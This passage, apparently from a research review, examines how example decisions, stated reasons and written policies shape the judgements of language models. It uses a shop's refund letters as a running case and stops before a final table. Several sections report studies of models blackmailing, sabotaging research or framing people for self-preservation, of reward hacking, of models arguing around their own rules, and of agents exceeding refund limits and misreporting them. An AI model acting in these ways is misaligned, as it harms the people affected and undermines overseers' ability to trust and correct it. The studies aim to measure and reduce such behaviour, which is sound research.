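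Knowing the community helped the models reproduce its general outlook but did little to improve their reactions to particular articles. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the community's attitude 63% of the time with the article alone, 62% with the community's name added, and 60% with the description and reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59%, 63% and 62% in the same three conditions.

Sarcasm shows the difference most clearly, because Gemini 2.5 Pro learned how much sarcasm to use but not what to be sarcastic about. About 22% of the real comments were sarcastic. Gemini was sarcastic 37% of the time when it had only the article, and 22% when it had the description and reasoned about it. But its chance of using a tone that the community had used for that article fell from 36% to 31%.

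Refunds could go wrong in the same way. If the shop and the model each pay 60% of claims, a monthly report will look fine even if the two would have paid different people. Wen and colleagues gave their models no sample comments, so examples might have improved the results. But five or ten comments would have to show what provokes the community as well as how it sounds.

### Selecting a character

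Examples might also suggest a character to the model, which might then make the right decisions by acting as that character would. An employer who tells new staff "you'll soon see what sort of people we are" hopes they will learn in a similar way.

Research on fine-tuning suggests that characters do spread beyond the cases that taught them. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) defines a persona as a consistent pattern of behaviour that a brief description can capture, such as "unsafe" or "sycophantic". The researchers trained models to show a persona in one kind of conversation, then measured how often it appeared there and in unrelated kinds. Across several families of models, the two rates followed a regular pattern:

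Φ⁻¹(*rate elsewhere*) ≈ *a* + *b* × Φ⁻¹(*rate in the trained kind*)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a distance along a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. If *a* were −1 and *b* were 1, for example, a persona that appeared in 50% of the trained conversations would appear in 16% of the others, and one that appeared in 84% of the trained conversations would appear in 50% of the others.

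How far a habit spreads also seems to depend on how close the trained character is to the model's usual one. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers used an opening text to give a model a role, such as a playful mentor or a competitor, and trained it in a bad habit while it played that role. One such habit, reward hacking, means earning a high score without doing the task properly, and it mostly stayed confined to the role. The researchers then repeated the experiment, but first trained the model to respond to 8,000 web texts in the role as it would outside it. This time the habit spread beyond the role. For the competitor role, their measure of how confined reward hacking was fell from 34.6 points to 2.0.

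In-context examples may have weaker effects than fine-tuning, but in Chen and colleagues' table, URIAL's three examples and instructions reduced the measure of harmful answers from 0.80 to 0.05, while training on LIMA's 1,000 examples left it at 0.82. One of the URIAL examples is about how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and all three end with a caution. A short prompt can therefore change what a model will do on a wide range of questions, although the written instructions may account for much of the change.

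In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether Claude Sonnet 4 would sabotage research and found that it behaved much worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. They think the new name partly detached the model from the character its safety training had built.

A name states no norm, so it can only have worked by evoking a character the model already knew. Xie and colleagues' Bayesian account of few-shot prompting suggests that examples work the same way. That would explain why three examples can have such a large effect, since the model already associates a familiar character with many decisions that the examples don't show.

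The eight warm letters fit more than one character. A generous shopkeeper who hates to disappoint anyone would have written them, and so would a scrupulous one who always makes good her own errors. The generous shopkeeper would pay the man who lost £30 through his own mistake, but the scrupulous one would refuse. The letters may therefore lead the model to adopt a character that is right about many customer service questions but wrong about this man.

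Selecting a character can't explain everything that models learn from context. Claude Opus 5 followed more than half of the arbitrary norms in NormGym, though no familiar character has a rule about leaving by the left door. But Wynn and colleagues suspect that the methods they tested for learning a group's norms mostly tracked patterns that the model already produced fluently. Bringing out the right character may be mostly enough for an organization with ordinary decent values, but one with peculiar rules will need to teach them separately.

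### Demonstrations with better reasons

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to stop a model from misbehaving in situations it had not been trained on. Their tests put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could protect itself or its goals by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. It did so in 22% of cases on average.

They first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI faced a similar temptation and didn't give in. Although every example showed the right behaviour in nearly the same situation as the test, the rate fell only to 15%. They then had the model write new transcripts with extra instructions in its prompt, such as to be transparent and to take established rules seriously, and removed those instructions before training. The new transcripts discussed ethics and values much more, and training on them brought the rate down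 to about 3%.

The two sets of examples differed in more than whether they gave reasons. In a sample from the first set, the model already analysed its situation and goals before declining. In a sample from the second, it also planned to document the problem, object to an unfair decision and use proper channels, so its conduct was better as well as its explanation. The fall from 15% to 3% shows the value of thoughtful examples, and the stated reasons probably account for a large part of it.

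Another of their experiments is stronger evidence that the model learned more than actions to copy. In these examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice but is never tempted itself. A model given three million tokens of these examples did as well on the tests as one given about 85 million tokens of AIs resisting temptation. If the model had only learned to copy what an AI does in a given situation, the advice examples would not have helped, because the AI in them never faces the situation used in the tests.

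The quality of the advice mattered a lot. As the last step in preparing these examples, Claude rewrote each reply to fit the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have. When the researchers skipped this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training.

### The same cheese, two different lessons

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that closely resembles the shop's problem. It used conversations in which an AI says which cheeses it likes, preferring cream cheese to Brie, for example. The preferences would suit an AI that values affordable things, one that favours American things, or one that just likes those cheeses.

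The researchers trained two copies of a small base model, Llama 3.1-8B. The first copy started with documents explaining that the AI liked these cheeses because they were affordable, and the second with documents explaining that it liked them because they were American. Both copies then trained on the same cheese conversations. Afterwards, the first preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

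The explanation had settled what the examples left open. The documents had a weaker effect alone than with the conversations, so the examples also contributed. We can imagine giving a model the shop's eight letters and one of two handbooks. One handbook explains that the shop answers for its own mistakes, and the other that small refunds are a cheap way to keep customers. If the model learned from the handbook as well as the letters, it should refuse the £30 under the first handbook and pay it under the second.

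Li and colleagues also tried the method on dilemmas like Anthropic's, with two larger models. Their documents explained, among other things, how fear of being shut down can distort an AI's judgement. Documents and demonstrations together reduced misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Either one alone reduced it much less. But with a very large number of demonstrations that included step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents.

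The researchers also compared explaining rules with making them more detailed. Three versions of the documents shared five core rules. The first gave only the rules, the second added the values behind them, and the third added many sub-rules until it was as long as the second. Both additions improved behaviour in new situations. Adding values did more to reduce policy misuse, the researchers' term for a model reinterpreting its own rules to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, policy misuse fell from 20% with the rules alone to 12% with sub-rules and 2% with values.

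### When the reason made little difference

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (November 2026) got a less encouraging result in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to follow five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America and prefer certain cheeses. One version learned the rules without any reasons. Another learned that it must follow them because its constitution said so. A third learned that the four rules besides favouring America served American interests. For example, it should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust.

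The models learned these motivations. When the researchers asked the second and third versions why they had made a choice, one cited its constitution and the other benefits to America. Yet the three versions differed little on tests of honesty and harmful behaviour.

The researchers then tried to undo the training by rewarding the models for answering harmful requests that had been rewritten as maths problems. All three versions learned to do this, and by the end they were about equally harmful. In 92% of their harmful answers they first argued that their rules didn't apply, in one case because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". After the same treatment, the original model argued this way in 34% of its harmful answers. Having a reason for the rules didn't make the models less likely to argue that the rules didn't apply.

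This doesn't directly contradict Li and colleagues' result, because Li and colleagues didn't reward their models for breaking the rules. Khursheed and colleagues also used one fairly small model and trained it only once on each set of rules, so they could have missed a modest difference.

The kind of reason may matter as well, because a reason can only help with a new case if it identifies what made the old decisions right. "Refunds bring customers back" is a true reason for many refunds, but it also supports paying the man who made his own mistake, which "our advice caused the loss" does not. Protecting America's reputation is an odd ground for refusing to help a criminal, and a model could follow it faithfully and still help if it decided that one private answer would do America no harm. The values in Li and colleagues' documents were closer to the point of each rule.

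### Reasons inside a prompt

All of these comparisons involved training. A prompt with eight letters is a much smaller intervention, and there is less evidence about the effect of adding reasons to it.

Gröner and Chiou (2026) studied a closely related question in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*. People edited ten summaries by GPT-4o to suit either children or busy managers. For one group, the prompt for each new summary included up to five earlier summaries with the person's edits. For another, the model listed the preferences it inferred from the edits and updated the list as the person made more. By the last summary, the drafts needed significantly less editing only in the group with written preferences.

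However, that group had only eight people, and they seem to have grown tired, since all of them mostly cut sentences. The lists were also poor. One recorded that the user had shortened a summary significantly, but it gave no lengths, so the model didn't make later summaries shorter. The lists also contained very little about why someone had removed a passage. So this tested adding rough rules to examples, and it doesn't show what good reasons would do.

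The training experiments offer some guidance for prompts. Cheese preferences are as ambiguous in a prompt as they are in training, and an explanation removes the ambiguity in the same way. Kutasov and colleagues' second set of transcripts also began with a prompt. A paragraph of instructions was enough to make the model discuss its values and plan how to behave better.

These effects may not be the same size when the examples are in a prompt. Li and colleagues used 41 million tokens of documents that discussed the same principles in many settings, and eight letters with one clause each can't cover that range. A prompt may also be too weak to overcome what a model has learned in training. After Khursheed and colleagues rewarded their models for harmful answers, putting the constitution back into the prompt didn't restore the refusals.

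A clear reason in a letter might help more in a prompt than the training results suggest, because it works partly as an instruction and current models follow written norms well. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, did so in NormGym once the researchers told it the norm.

Someone also has to supply the reasons, from memory or from experts' records, and including them creates a new risk. If all eight letters say "because our advice was wrong", that phrase becomes part of the house style. A model that copies style could pay the man his £30 and warmly tell him it was because the shop's advice was wrong, when nobody there had advised him. Letters with different reasons would make this less likely, especially if one is a refusal explaining that the shop gave no advice. Anyone checking the model's replies should also compare the reason in each letter with the facts of the complaint.

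## Experiments with past decisions beside a written policy

The shop's manager could also write her policy down and put it in the prompt above the letters. An office that wants a model to decide refunds or warranty claims often has both a written policy and a file of past decisions, and the two may disagree. Researchers have tested which one a model follows, and whether it decides better with the policy, the past decisions or both.

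### The hot-water refund

*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, by Junwei Yao and colleagues, reports the experiment closest to the work of a refund desk. The researchers paraphrased nine public policies, including Airbnb's refund rules and Apple's warranty, as five or six numbered criteria each. They wrote 310 requests and kept 65 close calls that their main model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, sometimes approved and sometimes refused. They instructed the model to decide by applying the written criteria to the facts.

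The researchers placed three past cases beside each request. Each case was a copy of the request with a few details changed so that the policy called for either approval (a strong case) or refusal (a weak case). The researchers could then change the recorded decisions without changing the facts, or swap the strong cases for weak ones.

In one request, a guest asks Airbnb for a refund because the hot water runs out after about ten minutes of showering. The policy covers advertised amenities that don't work, but not minor inconveniences. Without past cases, DeepSeek approved the refund in three of six attempts. It was also tested with a record of three past requests that had weak grounds for a refund: a shower head that sprayed slightly to one side, hot water that ran out because the guests had left the tap on for an hour, and a complaint that arrived three weeks after checkout with no evidence.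 DeepSeek never approved the new refund when the record showed that all three requests had been refused, and always did when it showed that they had been approved. In one of those approvals, it explained that the hot water was an amenity that didn't work and cited the relevant criterion, so the answer looked like an ordinary application of the policy.

These are DeepSeek's approval rates for all 65 requests. With no past cases, it approved 51.5%.

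| Recorded decision in the past cases | Beside three strong cases | Beside three weak cases |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| None | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| Refused | 6.4% | 32.1% |

Changing only the recorded decisions from refusals to approvals raised DeepSeek's approvals by 39.1 points, averaged over the two columns. The effect appeared under all nine policies.

Some of this is defensible. Under the result model of precedent, a company that paid for a crooked shower head should presumably pay for cold showers too, because the new claim is stronger. A clerk who trusted the record would therefore have grounds to follow it. But refusing a claim over a shower head is no reason to refuse a stronger one. DeepSeek's approvals still fell from 58.5% to 32.1% when the researchers marked the weak cases as refused, so it was repeating past refusals that didn't justify refusing the new claims.

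Instructions only partly reduced the effect. In a separate run, it was 39.0 points with no extra instruction, 21.8 with a warning that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria were decisive, and 29.1 with an instruction not to rely on past decisions. Written reasoning before the answer also reduced the effect only partly, from 55.1 points to 37.5 on six made-up policies.

### Which models follow the record

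Yao and colleagues gave the same requests to three Claude and three GPT models. They also wrote a second set of past cases, changing only the details relevant to the disputed criterion. For the hot-water request, this would mean changing how badly the water failed but not when the guest complained.

In the table, the effect of recorded decisions is the change in the approval rate, in percentage points, when the cases record approvals instead of refusals. The effect of facts is the change when strong cases replace weak ones and no case records a decision. An asterisk marks an effect not distinguishable from zero.

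| Model | Recorded decisions, first set | Recorded decisions, second set | Facts, first set | Facts, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | +51.9 | −23.8 | −12.1* |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | +31.3 | −22.1 | −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | +23.1 | −27.2 | −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4* | −3.6* | −19.0 | −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | +36.4 | −19.5 | −30.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8* | +2.3* | −12.8 | −25.1 |
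| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1* | −7.9 | −27.2 | −41.0 |

The smallest model in each family, Haiku and Luna, followed the recorded decisions, and so did the middle-sized Sonnet. The study detected no positive effect in Terra or in the two largest models, Opus and Sol. Sol moved slightly against the record with the second set. An average near zero can result from shifts in opposite directions. With the second set, recorded approvals made Opus more likely to approve 11 of the requests and less likely to approve 20.

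Larger models followed the prompt's instructions more closely both here and in the earlier label-flipping studies. In those studies, the examples were the main guide to what the researchers wanted, and large models followed altered labels more than small ones did. Here the results look reversed because the prompt gave priority to the written criteria. Models in the same family also differ in more than size, so a company can't assume that its next model will behave like the current one.

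The effect also depended on how closely the past cases resembled the request. When they were near-copies of it, changing their recorded decisions moved DeepSeek's approvals by 39.6 points. When they were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the change was only 6.3 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Few companies will have three near-copies of every new complaint, so the 39.6-point figure probably overstates the effect in ordinary use.

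But many systems search the file for the most similar cases, which makes close matches more likely. The researchers tested this with a keyword search that picked three cases from a store of 780. When they reversed every decision in the store, DeepSeek's approvals moved 24.9 points towards the wrong records. They still moved 15.6 points after the researchers removed all near-copies of the request. Opus and Sol showed no detectable shift towards the wrong records.

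### Facts that push the other way

Past cases still affect the model's decisions when their recorded decisions are removed. The strong cases in the hot-water example were a host who cancelled the day before check-in, a winter stay with no hot water at all, and a flat with no running water. When shown these cases without decisions, DeepSeek refused the refund all six times and called ten minutes of hot water a minor inconvenience. When shown the weak cases, also without decisions, it granted the refund all six times.

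All six Claude and GPT models moved in the same direction with both sets of cases. The recorded decisions affected Opus and Sol least, but the facts in the second set affected them most, moving each by about 41 points.

Neither copying nor learning the organization's norms explains this result. A model that copied would pay more readily after seeing people who plainly deserved refunds. A clerk who followed the policy would give the same answer whichever three cases they had seen, because the policy and the request stay the same and a case with no decision has no authority under any theory of precedent.

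Yao and colleagues suggest two explanations, and their data don't favour either. The model may work out what the new request lacks compared with the strong cases, and treat that difference as decisive even if the policy doesn't. Or the strong cases may make a mild complaint seem milder by comparison. The first would be an attempt at legal reasoning, since lawyers often distinguish new cases from old ones, but the model would be relying on a difference that doesn't matter under the policy.

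Adding correctly decided past cases can make a strong model's decisions worse. Three people who had not helped to write the materials judged 40 of the requests using only the policy. GPT-6.1 Sol agreed with their consensus in 94.9% of decisions when it had no past cases. When the search supplied similar past cases with correct decisions, agreement fell by 15.4 percentage points for Sol and 19.7 for Opus. The policy didn't directly settle 35 of the 40 requests, so other careful people might disagree with the consensus.

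The researchers wrote all the requests and past cases with the help of an AI model, and chose requests that DeepSeek found difficult, so the effects might be weaker with real files. The shop's manager should still be aware of this effect, because the obvious way to improve her file is to add letters about large losses. Beside those letters, a claim from a customer who lost £12 by following the shop's bad advice might look too trivial to pay, although the norm applies whatever the sum.

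### A correct exception, then a wrong one

Models can also treat their own earlier decisions as precedents. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents built on models small enough to run on one graphics card. Each agent went through a queue of ten items and could act on an item, skip it or ask the user. The agent was not allowed to act on the seventh item. In the refund queues, for example, that item was a refund that exceeded the agent's approval limit and that no manager had approved.

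The researchers varied only the third item. It was ordinary in half of the trials and a look-alike in the rest, such as another refund over the limit that did have a named manager's approval, so paying it was correct. An agent that judged each item separately would treat the seventh item the same way in both versions.

All 13 models committed more violations after the look-alike, although the increase was tiny in the least affected. In the most affected, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, the share of trials without a violation fell from 94.5% to 47.1%. Qwen3.5-9B would have seemed safe to a company that tested it only on queues of ordinary items, where 99.5% of its trials had no violation, but that share fell to 76.6% after the look-alike.

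The agents seem to have copied the outcome without its reason. When the researchers edited the history so that the agent had skipped the look-alike, it became more likely to skip the forbidden item too. The same edit to an ordinary item had only about a fifth of the effect. Similarity in refund amounts also mattered, though the amount of an earlier refund had nothing to do with whether a manager had approved the forbidden one, which was for $2,400. Qwen3.5-4B paid the forbidden refund 13.5% of the time after a correctly approved refund of $210 and 56.2% of the time after one of $2,150.

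Writing each item's status next to it removed at least 87% of the effect in every model tested. Where the researchers compared this with restating the rule, adding the status removed more of the effect. But the status also gives the agents the answer, so adding it is more useful for diagnosing the problem than for fixing it. The result suggests that the agents' main difficulty was checking whether the condition for an exception held in the current case.

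Some agents also copied the reason. In a closing summary, Qwen3.5-9B reported "2 large refunds over $200 that had manager approval", but only one of them did. When the third item was ordinary, the same model stopped at the same refund, noticed that the refund lacked approval and asked the user what to do. A model writing refund letters could copy the phrase "because our advice was wrong" in the same way, and anyone who read only the letters would think the decisions were sound.

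Model size was at best a rough predictor of how many points a model lost. The three models that use more than 25 billion parameters at once lost between 0.3 and 5.2 points. The worst model uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, and the second worst, Qwen3.5-4B, has fewer than 5 billion. But an 8-billion-parameter model lost just 3.8 points.

In the main experiment, the prompt didn't state the rule, so the agents had to infer it from each item's record. A written rule didn't prevent the problem. In a simulated telephone company, the researchers told four models never to lift a line's suspension after the contract had ended, and let them reason before acting. Nemotron-3.5 broke this rule in 18 of 384 trials after an ordinary account change, and in 237 of 384 after correctly lifting another suspension. The other three models broke the rule less often, but they too broke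 it more after correctly lifting a suspension.

Training on contrasting cases largely fixed the problem. Tian and colleagues built queues that contained both a look-alike and a forbidden item, recorded how a less affected model handled them, and trained eleven of the agents on its decisions. All eleven then avoided violations in nearly every trial. Training on queues without a look-alike made at least one agent worse. IBM's granite-4.2-8B avoided violations in 42.1% of trials after that training, compared with 81.8% before any training. The training changed the models' weights, but the results support the same advice for a prompt, which is that a letter granting an unusual refund should appear beside a similar letter refusing one.

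### Where past cases do better than rules

Past cases can also give a model information that the written rules leave out. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) compared cases with rules for five groups. Three were Reddit communities, where the task was to decide whether moderators should keep or remove a comment. The other two were groups of people who had often seen abuse online, and the task was to predict how toxic they would find a post. The people in one of these two groups had also been targets of abuse.

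The model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, worked either from written guidelines or from the 15 most similar past cases. When given cases, it judged one at a time whether each applied as a precedent, and the final decision followed from the cases it accepted. In four of the five groups, this was 20.8 to 32.9 points more accurate than using the guidelines. In the fifth, r/AmItheAsshole, a forum where people ask who was at fault in a quarrel, the gain was 10.6 points and not statistically significant.

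People did the same tasks, and their accuracy depended on the procedure. In the same four groups, they were 16.0 to 23.3 points more accurate with cases than with rules when the decision had to follow from the cases they had accepted. But their own final verdicts after reading the cases were no more accurate than those of people who had the rules. An ordinary few-shot prompt is more like this second arrangement, because it shows the model some cases and leaves it free to decide. Chen and Zhang couldn't test that version with GPT-4 Turbo because the cases wouldn't all fit in its prompt.

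The comparison also put the written rules at a disadvantage. Both toxicity groups had the same guidelines, so the guidelines couldn't explain how the groups differed. The correct answer was whatever the community or group had actually decided, so a model could often succeed by repeating the usual outcome for similar items. This doesn't invalidate the gains, but they are stronger evidence that cases convey what a group tends to decide than that the model had learned the group's reasons.

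Published guidelines seem to be a poor guide to local norms. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) found that models given written rules were only moderately accurate on Reddit. They did poorly on rules specific to one community and better on rules that nearly every community has, such as bans on hate speech.

A company can give a model both written rules and past decisions. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, gave two models, Jev and Laya, a full list of rules and measured the effect of adding five similar past decisions. For each post, the models had to name the rule it broke or answer that it broke none. Both models take ordinary text but return a choice with a probability instead of writing a reply, so chat models may behave differently.

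| Test | Jev, rules only | Jev, rules and cases | Laya, rules only | Laya, rules and cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six large Reddit communities | 52.7% | 65.1% | 38.1% | 36.7% |
| Wider set of Reddit communities | 48.4% | 53.6% | 35.8% | 37.1% |
| Facebook's hate-speech policies | 29.4% | 51.6% | 6.2% | 15.5% |

Jev improved in all three tests, while Laya improved little on Reddit and still scored low on the Facebook policies. Jev scored even higher on Reddit with the cases alone, at 72.5% and 58.3%, but that condition was easier because the possible answers were limited to rules broken in the retrieved cases. Using the cases alone also made Jev more lenient. In the wider set of communities, it named the right rule for 26.5% of violations with cases alone and 43.9% with both rules and cases.

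One of the Facebook tests suggests how the past decisions helped. The researchers replaced the policy names in those decisions with arbitrary codes and gave no other description of the policies. Jev still chose the right answer 52.5% of the time, slightly more than the 50.9% with the real names. Since the codes carried no meaning, it must have been matching new posts to old ones. This works well when similar posts break the same rule, but it would fail on the shop's request for 30 pounds.

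### When the policy is detailed

Past decisions lose their advantage over a written policy when the policy is thorough. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, which two or three of the researchers had judged by hand. One prompt contained a policy of about 3,000 words, and the other contained past decisions by Bluesky's moderators and software.

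The study scored the models with *F*₁, which combines the share of harmful posts that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect result. On a random sample of posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 scored 0.60 with the policy and 0.59 with the best choice of past decisions as examples. Bluesky's existing system scored 0.22. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also did about equally well with either prompt, but most of the open models did worse with examples. Using examples cost 2.7 times as much as using the written policy with Gemini and 32 times as much with GPT-5.6, because many of the examples contained pictures.

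Models did best with typical examples of each kind of violation. They did much worse with the past posts most similar to the new one, which led them to flag too many harmless posts, often for rudeness. Chen and Zhang also used the most similar cases but got good results. Their procedure made the model reject cases that didn't apply, which may explain part of the difference, although the tasks and models also differed.

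Even typical examples made some models too strict. With them, Google's open model Gemma 4 caught 92% of the harmful posts in the random sample, up from 67% with the policy, but the share of its warnings that were right fell from 42% to 31%. The prompt held ten examples of each kind of violation and only ten safe posts, though nearly all posts on Bluesky are harmless. The model may have learned the usual outcome from the examples, as a model might from eight letters that all grant a refund.

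Majumdar and colleagues also varied how much of the policy the models saw. The detailed rules, including exceptions, improved every model's score. The principles behind the rules helped some models more than others. In the training experiments of Li and colleagues, stating the values helped more than adding sub-rules, but those experiments addressed models that argued their way around their own rules. Sorting posts gives a model no reason to do that, and mostly requires knowing which posts the policy covers.

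### A precedent with its reason attached

Like the shop's letters, nearly all the past cases in these experiments contained facts and an outcome but no reason. A court judgment also includes the reason. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to decide an appeal based on a real war crimes case from the former Yugoslavia. A general had supported an army that attacked civilians, and the question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he had "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes. The prompt included the facts, both sides' arguments, the tribunal's statute, the lower court's judgment and one earlier appeal decision.

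The experiment varied the precedent and the defendant's character, which had no bearing on the legal question. The precedent held either that specific direction was necessary or that it wasn't. The defendant was either a remorseful man who later worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant one who had mocked the tribunal. In two of the four combinations, sympathy and precedent favored different results, so those cases can show which of the two a decision followed.

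GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character. Law students in an earlier experiment with the same materials had done much the same, while 31 US federal judges had given less weight to the precedent and more to sympathy. *Silicon Formalism* (2026), a follow-up, reports that other leading models also followed the law.

So even an older model can take the stated ground from a precedent, apply it to new facts and ignore a tempting but irrelevant detail. It had a lot of help, because the ground was the main legal dispute in the case and both sides had written arguments about it. When a refund letter mentions bad advice only in passing, a model has much less reason to check whether any was given. The look-alikes in Tian and colleagues' queues also showed why they were exceptions, but the small agents still applied the permission to items that had none.

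The experiment also raises the question of which norm a model should learn. Posner and Saran tried and failed to make GPT-4o decide as the federal judges had. They suspected that the model's safeguards might be responsible, or that it was following the official account of judging, in which judges simply apply the law. In Argyris and Schön's terms, GPT-4o followed the judges' espoused theory rather than their theory-in-use. Most people would probably want a court to simply apply the law. But if the shop's staff quietly pay customers in distress regardless of the policy, a model that relies on the policy and the reasons in the letters may never learn this practice.

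### Requests of a new kind

A policy can cover a new kind of request for which the file of past decisions has no similar case. Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned*, tested how well a 27-billion-parameter Korean office assistant handled such requests. For each request, the model chose among seven actions, such as answering from the policy, looking something up, asking for a missing fact, passing the matter to a person or refusing. "Learned" in the title refers to training, so the results apply only indirectly to examples in a prompt.

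On policies like those in its training, the model chose correctly about 94% of the time. Writing out its reasoning before deciding did not detectably improve its accuracy and took far longer. The researchers then wrote 300 requests under new policies, with a hidden program determining the correct action. On these requests, the model chose correctly 70.7% of the time without reasoning and 88.0% with it.

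The new test included 30 pairs of requests that were alike except for one condition, which changed the right action. In one pair, a customer asked about an insurance claim. The assistant should answer if the notes gave the claim's current status and look it up if they didn't. A model that relied on overall resemblance would get one request in each pair wrong. The model got both requests right in 36.7% of pairs without reasoning and 80.0% with it.

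Han and colleagues also tried to teach these distinctions with more examples. They trained one version of the model on contrasting pairs for three distinctions, such as when to look something up and when to answer directly, and another version on the same amount of randomly chosen training text. The pairs improved accuracy by 17.5 and 20.0 points on two distinctions. Accuracy on the third hardly changed, perhaps because the model was already good at it. The pairs didn't cover a fourth distinction, when to refuse and when to pass the matter to a person, and the researchers detected no improvement on it.

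This result comes from one model and a set of invented policies, and a larger model may generalize further from good examples. But if the result holds for prompts, even a well-chosen set of letters about bad advice and customers' own mistakes could fail to help the model with a parcel that arrived late. It would have to rely on the written policy, and Han and colleagues' model still chose the wrong action in 12% of the new requests, even with time to reason.

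## Studies of real decision records and expert practice

In most of the experiments so far, researchers knew the right answer because they had written the rule or had a policy that stated it. But an organization with a file of old decisions often knows only what its staff decided, not which facts they gave weight to, and the staff may not know either. Some researchers have tried to recover the know-how behind such records, with statistics or by asking a language model to read them.

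### Estimating a decision policy

Psychologists have long studied expert judgement by listing the features of each case, which they call cues, and looking for the weights that best predict what the expert decided. These weights are the expert's decision policy. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) applied this method to organizations and language models.

The method gives each case a score:

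*J* = β₀ + β₁*C*₁ + β₂*C*₂ + …

Each *C* is a cue, each β is its weight, and β₀ is a general leaning towards yes or no. Weller and Barkett used logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability of a yes, with a penalty that keeps the weights from growing large just to fit chance patterns. They estimated one set of weights from an organization's decisions and another from a model's decisions, then compared the two by cosine similarity:

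cos θ = (**β**_org · **β**_model) / (‖**β**_org‖ ‖**β**_model‖)

The numerator multiplies each pair of matching weights and adds up the products. Dividing by the lengths of the two weight vectors means that only the proportions between the weights count. The result is 1 if the proportions are identical, 0 if the two policies have nothing in common and −1 if they are opposite.

Suppose the shop and a model weigh three features of a complaint like this:

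| Feature | Shop's weight | Model's weight |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's advice was wrong | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| The customer complained promptly | 0.6 | 0 |
| The sum is small | 0 | 0.8 |

Both lists have a length of 1, so the cosine is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.48.

Suppose each feature counts as +1 when present and −1 when absent, and a positive total makes a refund more likely than a refusal. The shop then favours a refund whenever its advice was wrong, and the model favours one whenever the sum is small. If bad advice and small sums usually go together, the two will agree on most complaints, and anyone who checks only the decisions will think the model has learned the shop's policy, although the cosine of 0.48 shows that it hasn't.

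This method needs both refunds and refusals, and cases where the features vary independently, so it can't help with the eight letters. It also doesn't measure how generous a clerk is overall, so a lenient clerk and a strict one who weigh the features in the same proportions would have a cosine of 1.

### A thousand human-rights rulings

Weller and Barkett first tried this on 1,000 decisions by the European Court of Human Rights about the right to a fair trial. The court had found a violation in half of them. A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, coded each case for 45 yes-or-no features, such as delay and access to a lawyer. Ten models then decided the cases from structured profiles.

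With no guidance, the models' cosine similarity to the court ranged from −0.211 to 0.844. Neither a model's price nor its scores on general benchmarks predicted where it would fall. The researchers then described the court's past policy to the models in words, as a list of strong, moderate and weak indicators. These are the results for five of the ten:

| Model | No guidance | Told the court's policy |
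|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.844 | 0.889 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.824 | 0.869 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.592 | 0.768 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.057 | 0.625 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.211 | 0.695 |

Eight of the ten models moved towards the court's policy, but only the last three in the table showed a statistically significant improvement. Mistral Large and DeepSeek-v3.2 had also started near zero, but their changes were not significant. So the description helped some of the poorly aligned models a great deal and others little, if at all.

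In another version, the researchers showed each model how its weights had differed from the court's and told it to correct itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved even more with this feedback than with the description. Grok 4.1 Fast, which had started at 0.842, fell to about 0.50, so this kind of feedback can evidently worsen a policy that was already close to right.

Models that weighed the features more like the court did tended to reach its verdicts more often, with a correlation of 0.85 across all the models and versions.

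Part of the improvement is expected, since the researchers told the models which weights to use and then measured whether they used them. But three models scored above 0.82 without any information about the court's past policy. Weller and Barkett think this is because the court follows a stable, public body of law that models can learn in training. So if a famous institution put its old rulings in a prompt and got good decisions, the rulings might have contributed little.

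The weights describe only part of what the court does. When the researchers used them to rank cases by how likely a violation was, a violation ranked above a non-violation about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A weighted sum also can't express a rule such as "delay counts only if the applicant didn't cause it", so a high cosine shows agreement on the part of the court's reasoning that a weighted sum can express.

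The study's prompts also never included past rulings as examples. The study shows that a written policy can change how a model weighs a case, so it is only indirect evidence about few-shot prompting.

### Credit records without the bank's decisions

The second set of records was the German Credit data, which describe 1,000 loans by 20 features and label each one good or bad. Five models judged the loans, and the researchers compared the models on 600 of them, half good and half bad. The last column gives the cosine after the models read a description of the policy estimated from the data.

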